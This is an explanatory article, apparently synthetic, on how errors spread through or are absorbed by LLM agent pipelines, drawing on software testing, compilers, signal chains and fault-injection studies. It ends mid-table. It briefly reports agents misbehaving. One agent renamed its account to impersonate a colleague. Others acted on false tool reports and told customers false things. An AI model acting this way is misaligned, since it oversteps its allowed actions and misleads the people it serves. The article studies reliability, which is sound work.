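# When intermediate steps in an agent pipeline absorb errors rather than amplify them

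## How an error moves through an agent pipeline

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a database, running code or writing a document, to reach a goal. It usually works in steps, each starting from what earlier steps produced. The chain or network of steps is called an agent pipeline, and each step, together with its input and output, is called a stage. A stage can be a call to a language model, a tool call, a search, a check or a summary. Because later stages build on earlier ones, a mistake near the start can spoil the final result. Whether it does depends on what the stages in between do to the mistake, so a long pipeline doesn't have to fail, contrary to a common view.

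Suppose a manager asks an agent whether the company should rent a second warehouse. The agent uses a tool to read this year's sales from a database, computes growth over last year, writes a short summary, and uses it to make a recommendation. Sales were $4.0 million last year and $4.4 million this year, so true growth is 10%. But the database query wrongly counts refunded orders as sales, so the tool returns $4.8 million.

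### One wrong figure, four stages

The terms fault, error and failure come from dependable computing, the engineering of systems people have to rely on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language-model agents. A fault is the cause, here the bad query. An error is the wrong content now in the pipeline, here the $4.8 million and anything wrong that later stages derive from it. A failure is a wrong final result, here bad advice about the warehouse. An error does not always lead to a failure. A stage absorbs an error if its output is less wrong than its input, passes it on if the output is equally wrong, and amplifies it if the output is more wrong.

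The model can absorb an error, pass it on or amplify it as soon as the tool replies. It may compare the tool's figure of $4.8 million with monthly totals from an earlier query, find that they add up to $4.4 million, and run a better query. More likely, it copies $4.8 million into its notes. It may also drop the decimal point and carry forward $48 million.

How the growth calculation affects the error depends on whether the agent calculates growth in dollars or as a percentage. Dollar growth comes out at $0.8 million instead of $0.4 million, so the error stays at $0.4 million. Percentage growth comes out at 20% instead of 10%, so a 9% error in this year's sales becomes a 100% error in the growth rate. If the query had also inflated last year's sales by 9%, the division would have cancelled the error in the growth rate.

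The next step is the summary. "Sales rose this year" is true and leaves the error out, while "Sales rose 20%" repeats the error. "Demand is surging and should keep growing at this pace" adds a forecast that even the wrong figure does not support.

Suppose the company's rule is to rent once growth exceeds 15%. At 20% the agent recommends renting, but at the correct figure of 10% it would have advised against it, so an error of ten percentage points has reversed the recommendation. Had the threshold been 25%, the agent would have advised against renting with either figure. If the manager had only asked how much more stock to order, the agent might have answered "20% more", which has the same ten-point error as its input.

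### The chance of an error and the size of an error

Two measures describe how a stage handles errors. The pass-through probability is the chance that an error in the stage's input leads to an error in its output. The gain is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the change in the input. A stage absorbs the error if its gain is below 1 and amplifies it if the gain is above 1.

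A stage can have a high pass-through probability and a low gain, or the reverse. If a stage averages four independent sales estimates, an error in any one of them always gets through, but at a quarter of its size, so the pass-through probability is 1 and the gain is 0.25. The 15% rule gives the correct advice for any sales figure up to $4.6 million, so it stops every overstatement of up to $0.2 million, but a larger one flips the decision. If most errors are small, few get through, but each one that does leads the company to the wrong decision about a warehouse. Judging this stage therefore requires knowing both how often its advice is wrong and how much harm the wrong advice does.

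Gain also depends on the input and the unit. In relative terms, the percentage calculation has a gain of 11 when true growth is 10%. If sales had really doubled, the same 9% overstatement would have made the growth figure only 18% too high, a gain of 2. A paragraph of prose or a plan of action has no obvious unit, so people arguing about long chains usually count outputs as right or wrong.

### The compounding formula

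The best-known of these arguments is one line long. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the whole succeeds only if every step does, then

success = pⁿ

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, a chain of 20 steps succeeds 36% of the time. At p = 0.99, the chance of success falls below one half at step 69. Engineers call this multiplication rule Lusser's law and still commonly use it. For example, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly uses it to calculate that ten agents in a row, each right 98% of the time, will all be right 81.7% of the time.

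Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used the formula to criticize language models as such. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. LeCun argued that each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, so the chance of staying inside that set shrinks exponentially with the answer's length. His slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors".

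The slide assumes that errors are independent, but the argument depends more on the assumption that they are unrecoverable, meaning that no later step corrects a wrong one. Miranda (2026) spells this out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and state the assumption explicitly, as a simplification that their experiments then drop. They also point out that gains in per-step accuracy compound too. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the length at which success falls to one half, from about 69 steps to about 138.

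Replies to the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* objected that LeCun's argument leaves out correction. A model that reasons in writing can produce a wrong answer, detect the error and revise it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text grows. One defender of LeCun's conclusion argued instead that the longer a model writes, the further its text drifts from its training data, and the less reason there is to expect good output. That may be true, but it means the error rate per step rises with length, whereas pⁿ assumes a fixed p.

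O'Reilly's article then adds a validation gate after each agent that catches 90% of bad outputs, which raises the effective success rate to 99.8% per agent and 98% for the ten-agent chain. This is a large gain, but the calculation still assumes that an error that gets past its own gate is never corrected. The chain's success rate therefore still drops below one half, at about 350 agents instead of 35.

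### Letting later steps correct earlier ones

Miranda proposes testing the formula against a chain with two states, right and wrong, in which a wrong state can become right again. Let e be the probability that the content is wrong after some step, f the chance that a step introduces an error into correct content, and c the chance that a step corrects wrong content. Content can be wrong after the next step in two ways: it was wrong already and the step did not correct it, or it was right and the step broke it. So

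e(next) = (1 − c)e + f(1 − e)

The stage's pass-through probability is 1 − c. When c = 0, the equation reduces to the compounding formula with p = 1 − f. For any c above zero, e levels off at f/(f + c), which is found by setting e(next) equal to e. The table uses f = 0.05 throughout and starts from correct content.

| Chance of correction per step (c) | Wrong after 5 steps | Wrong after 20 steps | Wrong after 100 steps |
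|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 32% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Even a 10% chance of correcting an error at each step halves the damage at step 20, and adding more steps after that has little effect.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,403 errors from 1,259 runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, working in browsers and desktop applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every one. The agents recovered from 725 of them, or 52%, without outside help. The share ranged from 46% to 66% across the other three models on desktop and browser tasks, and was 33% for GPT-5 on a separate set of web tasks. So the per-step correction rate, c, is above zero for these models, all of which are weaker than the best models of late 2026. It is also below 0.5, because at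 that rate 97% of errors would disappear within five steps, and nearly half of these lasted until the run ended.

Wang and colleagues report much bleaker results. They used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, including Magentic-One and teams built with AG2. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of runs, but no response removed it. Because the sample includes only failed runs, it would rarely contain an error that an agent fixed in time. The study therefore describes how errors go uncorrected, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents correct them.

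### Where the two-state model breaks

Some errors have c = 0 because nothing the agent does afterwards can undo them. If the agent in the warehouse example can sign the lease itself, finding the refunded orders a minute later does not cancel the lease. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would have ended the waiting but left the account renamed. A model of a pipeline with such actions needs a third state that a run cannot leave. Over a long enough run, even a small chance of entering that state at each step accumulates as the compounding formula describes.

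The other weak point is the assumption that c is constant. An error may be easiest to correct right after it occurs. Just after the tool call, the agent can still compare $4.8 million with the monthly totals, but two stages later only "sales rose 20%" may remain, with nothing to check it against. In an extreme case, the next step corrects an error half the time and no later step ever does. With f = 0.05, about 40% of chains would then be wrong after 20 steps and the share would keep rising, whereas a constant c of 0.5 would give 9%. The recoveries that Duan and colleagues recorded often came within a few steps. This would happen if errors became harder to correct over time, but it fits equally well with agents fixing the easy errors first and never being able to fix the rest.

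The value of f can also change. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Among models that answered directly, the more wrong answers a model saw in its own history, the more new mistakes it made, and larger models were no better protected. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect.

### Why success rates for whole tasks cannot settle it

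The success rates of agents on short and long tasks may give indirect evidence about f and c. The evaluation group METR publishes such data as time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant risk of failure per minute of human time fits the early data well. Each agent then has a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one task has a 25% chance of finishing a task twice as long. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps, and Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In February 2026, Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after new fits to METR's data suggested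 that the risk falls as a task proceeds.

The curves support neither reading. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve that seems to show falling risk can also come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with constant or even rising risk. Tasks of the same length do differ that much in difficulty, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its two-hour horizon and always failed on another third. It is just as hard to tell whether a pipeline makes fewer errors or corrects more of them. A 20-step pipeline with f = 0.05 and c = 0.5 ends up wrong 9% of the time, as does one that corrects nothing but introduces an error at only one step in 210. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports fast progress in public models,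 but a longer time horizon alone doesn't show whether those models make fewer errors or recover more often. Transcripts hint at better recovery, as researchers who read failed runs for METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that newer models adapted much more readily after a mistake than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the action that failed.

Going further requires looking at the steps inside a run. Zhao gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic and scored every step. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same task continued to step 48. The drop was mostly due to the longer prompt that came with the longer task. An engineer therefore has to measure f and c for each stage at that stage, in a pipeline about as long as the one where it will be used.

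## What compilers, software testing and signal chains show about absorbed errors

Engineers measured how errors move through the stages of a system decades before anyone chained language models together. They found several ways to absorb an error, each of which depends on a condition that a language-model stage may not meet.

### Measuring how software modules pass errors on

In *An Approach for Analysing the Propagation of Data Errors in Software*, Hiller, Jhumka and Suri (2001) call the pass-through probability of a program module its error permeability, with a separate value for each pair of input and output. They measured it in the control software of a machine that stops landing aircraft with a braked cable. For each input signal, they made 4,000 runs, flipping one bit in each, and compared each run with a clean run of the same landing. Any difference in a module's output counted as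 an error.

One route through the software leads from a sensor on the cable drum to the valve that sets the brake pressure. An error in the sensor reading reached the running count of the drum's rotation 48.0% of the time. Errors in the count reached the target pressure 47.7% of the time, errors in the target reached the valve command 88.4% of the time, and errors in the command reached the valve's hardware register 86.0% of the time. The chance that a sensor error travels the whole route is the product:

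0.480 × 0.477 × 0.884 × 0.860 = 0.174

The four modules together stop about five out of six errors on this route, although two of them pass on nearly every error they receive. The chance that an error survives the whole route is the product of its chances of surviving each module, so every extra module makes survival less likely. The compounding formula also multiplies probabilities, but those are the chances that each step adds no error.

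An error can also take several routes at once. Four routes lead from this sensor to the valve, with products of 0.174, 0.132, 0.053 and 0.002. *EPIC* (2004), a later paper by the same researchers, estimates the chance that at least one route carries the error. It multiplies together (1 − product) for every route and subtracts the result from 1, which gives about 32% here. The paper uses such figures only to rank signals, because the routes are rarely independent.

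These estimates have weaknesses that would matter more in an agent. Hiller and colleagues tested every module with flipped bits, but a module in the middle of a route receives an error that the previous module may have altered, making it easier or harder to stop. The results also changed with the method. The 2001 measurements gave 13 routes with a product above zero, while the 2004 measurements, which ended each comparison once an error had left the software and altered its sensor readings, gave three. Comparing runs also requires software that produces the same output each time. Two runs of a language model can differ even when no error has been introduced, so a difference doesn't prove that there was an error.

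To decide where to put checks, Hiller and colleagues calculated each module's error exposure, the average permeability of the connections leading into it. The module that reads the pressure sensor stopped every injected error, while the next module passed on 92% of errors in that reading. They advised against a check between the two, even though they had an accurate one available, because it would rarely have anything to catch. *EPIC* then tested this kind of advice. When errors entered only through the sensors, four checks at exposed points caught as many errors as seven checks. When errors arose anywhere in working memory, the four caught only slightly more than half as many as the seven. A language model can make a mistake even when its input is correct, so exposure alone is a poor guide to where an agent needs checks.

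### Absorbed errors and faults that never caused one

An absorbed error is a nuisance for software testers because it hides a fault that may do damage on another input. Voas and Miller's early-1990s paper *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research* lists three conditions for a failure: the program must execute the faulty line, the line must produce a wrong value (infection), and that value must reach the output (propagation).

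A tester measures each condition with a separate experiment. The tester first counts how often random inputs reach the line, then replaces the line with altered versions and counts how often they change the program's stored values. To measure propagation, the tester overwrites a variable with a random value mid-run and counts how often the output changes. If half of all inputs reach a line, 34.5% of those executions produce a wrong value and 30% of wrong values reach the output, a test has about a 5% chance of revealing the fault.

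A correct final output doesn't show that any stage absorbed an error, since the fault may never have caused one. In *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020) ran methods (small units of code) with real bugs from six Java projects 258,372 times. The method gave the right result in 46% of executions, but in all of those the bug had not produced a wrong value, so no error was absorbed within a method.

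When Jahangirova and colleagues ran the complete Closure Compiler, a tool that rewrites JavaScript, errors disappeared before the final output in 60 of 528 executions, or 11.4%. They had expected a higher rate because a full run chains many methods together, giving an error more chances to vanish. The figure is uncertain, since a single bug accounted for 41 of the 60 cases and earlier studies of other programs reported rates from 7.4% to 78%. In tests of individual methods, 3.7% of executions with artificial bugs absorbed an error, compared with none of those with real bugs. Artificial bugs can therefore make a system appear to absorb more errors than it does.

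### Hiding an error by discarding information

In *Squeeziness*, Clark and Hierons (2011) show how an error can vanish. Their example program should add 2 to a number but multiplies it by 3 instead. If the result is positive, the next line replaces it with the remainder after division by 4. For an input of 3, the correct intermediate value is 5 and the faulty one is 9, but both leave a remainder of 1. The two values collide, meaning later code maps them to the same output.

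Collisions happen when code discards information. Clark and Hierons measure the loss as squeeziness, which is the entropy of the input minus the entropy of the output, or H(I) − H(O). Entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify a value. Suppose a function takes an 8-bit number, any whole number from 0 to 255, and reports only whether it is odd or even. If all inputs are equally likely, the input has 8 bits of entropy and the output has 1, so the squeeziness is 7 bits. An error that changes the input from 44 to 108 doesn't affect the output, because both numbers are even.

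How many errors the function hides depends on the kind of error. Only the last bit decides whether a number is odd, so flipping any of the other seven doesn't change the answer. But a random wrong value has about an even chance of changing it. The table compares this function with one that reports whether the number of 1s among the eight bits is odd. Engineers use that second function to detect transmission errors because flipping any single bit changes its result.

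| What the function reports | Information lost | Random wrong values hidden | Single-bit flips hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the number is odd | 7 bits | 127 of 255 | 7 of 8 |
| Whether the number of 1s is odd | 7 bits | 127 of 255 | 0 of 8 |

The amount of lost information predicts how likely a stage is to absorb wrong values on average, but not how likely it is to absorb one particular kind of error. The size of the input matters too. Dropping the last 7 bits of a 32-bit number also loses 7 bits, yet only about one in 34 million random pairs of inputs gives the same output. Clark, Hierons and Patel (2019), in *Normalised Squeeziness and Failed Error Propagation*, therefore divide the loss by the information in the input, which gives 88% for the odd-or-even function and 22% for the 32-bit one. In experiments on real code, Patel, Hierons and Clark (2021) found that this share, calculated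 for a whole program, correlated strongly with the chance that the program absorbed an error.

A language-model stage that answers yes or no, or picks one of five categories, discards information in the same way. Unlike these functions, though, it may give different answers to two inputs that should get the same one, for instance because the wording changed. Discarding information also helps only if no later stage needs it, and the summary "sales rose this year" is useless for the warehouse rule. The wrong figure may also remain in the agent's notes, where another stage could use it. Voas and Miller advised programmers to make modules return more of their internal values so that tests would reveal errors. Agent designers face the same choice between hiding an error and being able to find it.

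### Keeping one mistake from causing many

Designers of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, had to solve the opposite problem, in which one error leads to false reports of others. Suppose a programmer forgets the closing bracket in `total = (price + tax;`. If the parser, the stage that works out the code's structure, keeps looking for the bracket, it reads the following lines as part of the same expression and reports mistakes in correct code.

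Panic-mode recovery stops this cascade. The parser reports one error, skips to a symbol that reliably ends a statement, such as the semicolon, and starts again at the next statement. Any other mistake in the skipped text goes unreported until the next attempt.

Skipping a damaged statement can itself cause a cascade of false errors. If that statement declared `price`, every later use of `price` looks like a mistake. Many compilers therefore give such a name a special error type after the first report. This type is compatible with every operation, and any expression that contains it also receives the error type, without another message. The original mistake still prevents the program from compiling, but the compiler has absorbed the false errors that would have followed.

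An agent can copy this method if a stage that detects a bad input passes on an explicit mark, such as "sales figure unavailable", and every later stage keeps it. A compiler's code enforces that rule, but a language model may replace the mark with a plausible number. The method also doesn't help with errors that no stage detects. The $4.8 million in the warehouse example is a well-formed figure, so it would never be marked.

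Compilers can also introduce errors. To save time, an optimising pass may replace a division by 2 with a shift of all bits one place to the right. In C, dividing −3 by 2 gives −1, because C rounds towards zero, but the shift normally gives −2. Translation validation guards against such errors. After each pass, a separate program tries to prove that the new version of the code computes the same results as the old one. If the proof fails, the compiler can keep the old version.

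In the two-state model from the previous section, this check lowers f, the chance that a step introduces an error. It doesn't change c, the chance of correcting an earlier error, because a faithful translation of a wrong program still passes. The check suits agent steps where equivalence can be defined exactly, such as converting a table from one format to another. A summary is supposed to differ from its source, so it can't be proved equivalent, but a program can still check that every figure in the summary appears in the source.

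### Whether early stages matter most

Radio engineers have an exact formula for how the order of stages affects the result. Each amplifier in a receiver strengthens the signal together with the noise that arrives with it, and adds noise of its own. Its noise factor F is the signal-to-noise ratio at its input divided by the ratio at its output, for a standard level of incoming noise, so an amplifier with F = 2 halves the ratio. Its power gain G is the factor by which it multiplies the power of whatever comes in. The Friis formula, which the engineer Harald Friis derived, gives the noise factor of the whole chain:

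F = F₁ + (F₂ − 1)/G₁ + (F₃ − 1)/(G₁G₂) + …

Suppose two amplifiers each have a gain of 10, but one has a noise factor of 2 and the other 10. Their combined noise factor is 2 + 9/10 = 2.9 with the quieter one first and 10 + 1/10 = 10.1 with the noisier one first, so the second order makes the signal-to-noise ratio 3.5 times worse. The first amplifier matters most because it has already made the signal ten times stronger when the second adds its noise.

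A weak first stage has the reverse effect. A long cable that lets through only a tenth of the power has a noise factor of 10, and the noisier amplifier behind it adds 9/0.1 = 90, for a total of 100. The cable weakens the signal as much as the incoming noise, so any noise added later is larger relative to the signal.

Early stages matter most in the signal-chain formula because the signal grows while later noise stays the same size. Text passing through an agent has no counterpart to that growth, so the same conclusion doesn't carry over. If no stage corrects anything, a mistake at step 1 and a mistake at step 20 are equally fatal. If every step has a 50% chance of correcting an error, a mistake with ten steps still to come survives about once in a thousand runs, while a mistake in the last step always survives, so the late stages matter most. Early stages become important again where errors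 get harder to correct over time, or where one error causes many more, as in a compiler without error recovery.

### Restoring the signal at every hop

Long communication lines show how much a chain gains from removing noise at each stage. Suppose a line sends each bit as +1 or −1 over 25 hops, and each hop adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Analogue relays pass on the noise with the signal, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of hops, to 0.2 × √25 = 1.0. The receiver misreads a bit when noise pushes it past zero, which is one standard deviation away, so it misreads about 16% of bits.

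A regenerative repeater instead classifies the signal at each hop as +1 or −1 and sends out a clean copy. It misclassifies a bit only if the noise from a single hop exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 10 million. Over all 25 hops, about 7 bits in a million come out wrong.

Later repeaters never correct a wrong decision, because they copy the wrong bit perfectly. The chain follows the compounding formula with c = 0 and works because f is tiny. Its advantage therefore depends on the noise being small relative to the distance between valid values. At a noise of 0.5 per hop, each repeater gets 2.3% of bits wrong, and after 25 hops both kinds of line deliver about 34% wrong bits.

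Regeneration also needs a known set of valid values. An agent has such a set for country names, product codes and a tool's options, so a stage can safely turn "Germny" into "Germany". It has none for annual sales, where $4.8 million is as valid as $4.4 million. Even with a known set, a stage may pick the wrong value. If it turns "Austra" into "Austria" when the writer meant Australia, the output is a valid country name and shows later stages no sign of the error.

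### What a later stage cannot restore

Information theory sets a firmer limit. Let X be the truth, Y a stage's input and Z its output. If Z depends on X only through Y, the data-processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing the input can't add information about the truth that the input did not contain. A repeater, for example, keeps later noise from building up, but it can't recover a bit that noise has already flipped.

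Once the warehouse agent's notes contain only "sales rose", a later stage can't tell from them whether growth was 10% or 20%. It needs another source, such as the database, the monthly totals or a person who knows about the refunds. Passing the original data along with the summary provides one. A language model's training is also a source, and lets it correct a wrong capital city, but contains nothing about one company's refunded orders. Voting among several attempts can't correct a wrong figure if they all start from it and have no other information.

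### Bit flips inside a language model

A language model is itself a chain of layers that each transform a long list of numbers, and hardware faults can flip bits in those numbers. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B) while the models ran 13 benchmarks. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming tasks.

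Flips in the last three or four layers did the most harm, though only slightly more than flips in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to having fewer later layers to correct the error. On a set of science questions, Phi-3.5-mini scored 85.2% without faults, about 81% to 82% with a flip in one of the first 29 layers, and just over 80% with a flip in one of the last three.

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in individual processor instructions while running six GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with at most 3.2 billion parameters each. On average, one flip crashed the run or changed the output 21.7% of the time, and eight flips did so 85.6% of the time. If each of the eight flips independently had a 21.7% chance of causing a crash or changed output, the rate would be 85.9%. The models therefore appear to have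 absorbed each flip about as well as if it had been the only one.

Some parts of a model absorbed far more errors than others. When a flip changed the output of a normalisation layer, which rescales numbers to a standard range, the share of wrong final outputs was generally below 2%. For the output layer, which scores the possible next tokens, that share exceeded 18% in the smallest Qwen3 model. The two studies showed no consistent link between a layer's depth and its vulnerability, since Chai and colleagues found the first layer most vulnerable in the larger Llama model.

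As with the repeaters, the GPT-2 models absorbed small errors more often than large ones. Flips in a number's low-order bits silently changed the output in less than 1% of runs, while flips in the bit that most affects its size did so in up to 23%. One of these larger flips turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

This tolerance does not extend to wrong content in a prompt. Normalisation can remove the deviation that a flipped bit causes in the model's arithmetic, but a wrong sales figure in the prompt leaves the arithmetic correct, so there is no deviation to remove.

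## How absorption is measured by injecting faults

Researchers now test agents by fault injection, much as Hiller and colleagues tested brake software. They insert a known fault at a chosen point and follow what later stages do with it. The method is harder to apply to an agent because the agent may never use the faulty item.

### Running the experiment

To measure how often the warehouse agent gives good advice despite a wrong sales figure, a researcher must first decide where to put the fault. A wrong figure in the database's reply tests every later stage, while one in the summary tests only the recommendation. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, changed the replies that tools gave to agents built on versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed the request instead. A program intercepted the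 agent's first tool call and altered one argument, so that a request about London became one about Manchester. The agent couldn't reject the wrong argument, but it could notice that the reply didn't fit the question.

The fault should keep the form of the item it replaces. An error message only tests whether the agent reacts to error messages, whereas a false figure of $4.8 million looks like any other sales figure. Kraishan changed numbers by 20% to 60%, dropped items from lists or replaced fields, without changing the tool's underlying data. For faults in prose, *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) used an injector instructed to make a minimal, fluent edit, such as changing a date or a quantity, and to preserve everything else. If the edit also made the text clumsy, a later stage might react to the style rather than to the wrong fact.

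The researcher then runs each task under the same settings with and without the fault, so that a few hard tasks don't distort the comparison. Software such as *AgentCheck* (2026) sits between the agent and its tools, where it can alter a reply and record every call. The record shows whether the agent received the fault and where the error disappeared. The injector needs testing too. Before collecting data, Kraishan checked on every task that each fault occurred exactly once, that a corrupted value kept its type, and that clean runs contained no injected faults.

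Finally, a person, a program or a language model judges the results, ideally without access to information about which runs contained a fault. A different ending in one clean run and one faulty run is weak evidence that the fault caused the difference, since two clean runs in Kraishan's experiment ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The researcher has to compare failure rates over many pairs.

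### Calculating how many faults got through

Suppose clean runs fail 20% of the time and runs with a fault fail 32% of the time. The difference of 12 points understates how often the fault got through, because a fifth of the runs would have failed anyway. Let q be the pass-through probability of all the later stages together. If an error that gets through always causes a failure, then

0.32 = 0.20 + (1 − 0.20)q

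q = (0.32 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20) = 0.15

So 15% of the faults got through. If only 70% of the faults were recorded as reaching a stage that used them, the other 30% could do no harm, and the share of used faults that got through is 0.15/0.70, or about 21%.

If only half of the unabsorbed errors caused a failure, 30% of the faults would have got through instead of 15%. The calculation also assumes that the fault and the ordinary causes of failure act independently. An agent that notices a strange figure and double-checks all its work would avoid some ordinary failures as well, which would make q look too small. The estimate needs many runs. With 100 clean and 100 faulty runs, the 95% confidence interval for q is about 0% to 30%. With 1,000 of each, it narrows to about 10% to 20%.

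Gurram's experiment covers 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash. These models are far from the best of late 2026. The altered argument raised the share of wrong results from 52.4% to 74.5%, so the formula gives a q of 46%.

Counting pairs directly gives a higher figure. With the fault, the agents failed 286 (55%) of the 516 tasks they got right in the clean run. They would probably have failed some of those 286 in a second clean run too. By chance, they also got 47 tasks right with the fault that they had failed in the clean run, and the formula subtracts these from the 286.

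### Faults that only look absorbed

Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with Gurram's injected faults. It wrote the tool call and the final answer in the same message, and the software accepted the answer without making the call. Its error rate was therefore almost the same without the faults (94.9%) as with them (95.4%), and an earlier analysis mistakenly credited it with rejecting 95% of them. Among the 376 pairs in which the altered call ran and no call failed, the error rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, a q of 61%. That comparison is no longer strict, because the choice of pairs depends on what happened in the faulty runs. Similarly, a fault that removed a tool took effect in only 71% of Kraishan's trials, and Kraishan excluded the rest.

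An agent can also use a wrong figure and still be right by chance. An agent that loses its evidence and guesses on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, so an unabsorbed error causes a failure only 75% of the time. Dividing the 15% in the example above by 0.75 to account for this gives 20%.

A pipeline can absorb a retrieval error when the model can answer from its training. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, describe a company chatbot that fails to find the passage defining GDPR, the European data-protection law, but still answers correctly. The pipeline absorbed this error only because the answer was public knowledge. But in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), models still adopted a corrupted tool result on 49.1% to 60.2% of the questions they answered correctly without a tool.

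Correct information may also arrive later and replace the error. Kraishan's faults affected a single call, so an agent that looked up the same value again received the right one, whether or not it had noticed a problem. The faulty refund query in the warehouse example, however, would return $4.8 million every time. An experiment with one-off faults therefore overestimates how well an agent would cope with a lasting bug.

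The score may also miss the damage. Kraishan scored recovery by the final state of the simulated environment, such as its files and bookings. If an agent reads a wrong value and only repeats it to the user, that state doesn't change and the run counts as recovered. A test of the warehouse agent would have the same flaw if it checked the decision about the lease but not the growth rate in the report to the manager, which could be false.

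### Whether the agent saw evidence against the fault

An agent that relies on a wrong value may have ignored evidence against that value or may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that an experiment can support the claim that an agent ignored evidence only if the evidence was visible before the agent first used the value. They call this requirement evidential validity.

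Researchers injected four kinds of fault into simulated airline and shop customer-service tasks, with 30 cases of each kind. They included a case only after finding a series of normal actions that would show the agent evidence of the fault in time. They ran a model on a task with a fault only if it had solved the same task without the fault. The five models, DeepSeek Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, completed 1,191 runs with injected faults in total. The table covers each model's first run of each case.

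| Fault | Evidence against it | Runs with evidence before first use | Runs that relied on the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to an earlier date | Outbound flight in the same reply | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| Payment type switched | Payment identifier in the same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| Option of an ordered item changed | The shop's product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
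| Booking change not saved, though the tool reports success | A new look at the booking | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

The last column leaves out control cases for the changed option, which is why its total is smaller.

Every run with a false return date shows that having the evidence was not enough. But the evidence mattered a great deal for the unsaved booking changes, where all 84 runs that lacked it at first use relied on the false report of success, compared with 17 of the 57 that had it.

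The models differed in whether and when they reread the booking. GPT-5.6 Luna always reread it before using the report, and relied on the false report in only one of 29 runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it, and GPT-5.6 Terra usually did so too late. Both relied on the false report in every run, so the rate alone doesn't distinguish their two weaknesses. Timing also varied between runs of the same model on the same case. In 11 of 89 repeated combinations of case and model, the evidence arrived early in one run and late or never in another.

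Agents that check early may differ in other ways from agents that don't, so He and colleagues also changed the interface by removing a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking. Agents then reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and none saw the evidence in time. The number of runs in which the agent relied on the fault rose from 76 to all 115. Absorption in this test therefore depended partly on the wording around the tool, which an experimenter could easily change without noticing.

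In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came after the agent had first used the false report, the agent no longer endorsed the report in its final message. A score based only on that message would count those errors as absorbed, although the agent had already told the customer something false or acted on it.

### Faults in a retrieval pipeline

Naveed and colleagues injected faults into five open-source pipelines that answer questions from a collection of documents. Such a pipeline may have a rewriter that rephrases the question and an embedder that turns it into numbers for a similarity search. A retriever then finds passages, a reranker may select the best ones, and a language model, called the generator, writes the answer. The injector altered a call while the pipeline ran, so later stages reacted as they would to a real fault.

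Naveed and colleagues injected faults into 634 runs, using only questions on which the pipeline had previously run without a fault. Language-model judges that did not know about the injections found a fault at the targeted stage in 345 runs and found none there in the other 289 (46%). The researchers selected 480 of the 634 runs, 30 for each of 16 combinations of pipeline and stage.

| Targeted stage | Runs | Fault confirmed at that stage | Confirmed faults with a wrong answer |
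|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 60 | 60 | 17 |
| Embedder | 150 | 150 | 19 |
| Retriever | 60 | 50 | 49 |
| Reranker | 60 | 29 | 26 |
| Generator | 150 | 33 | 17 |

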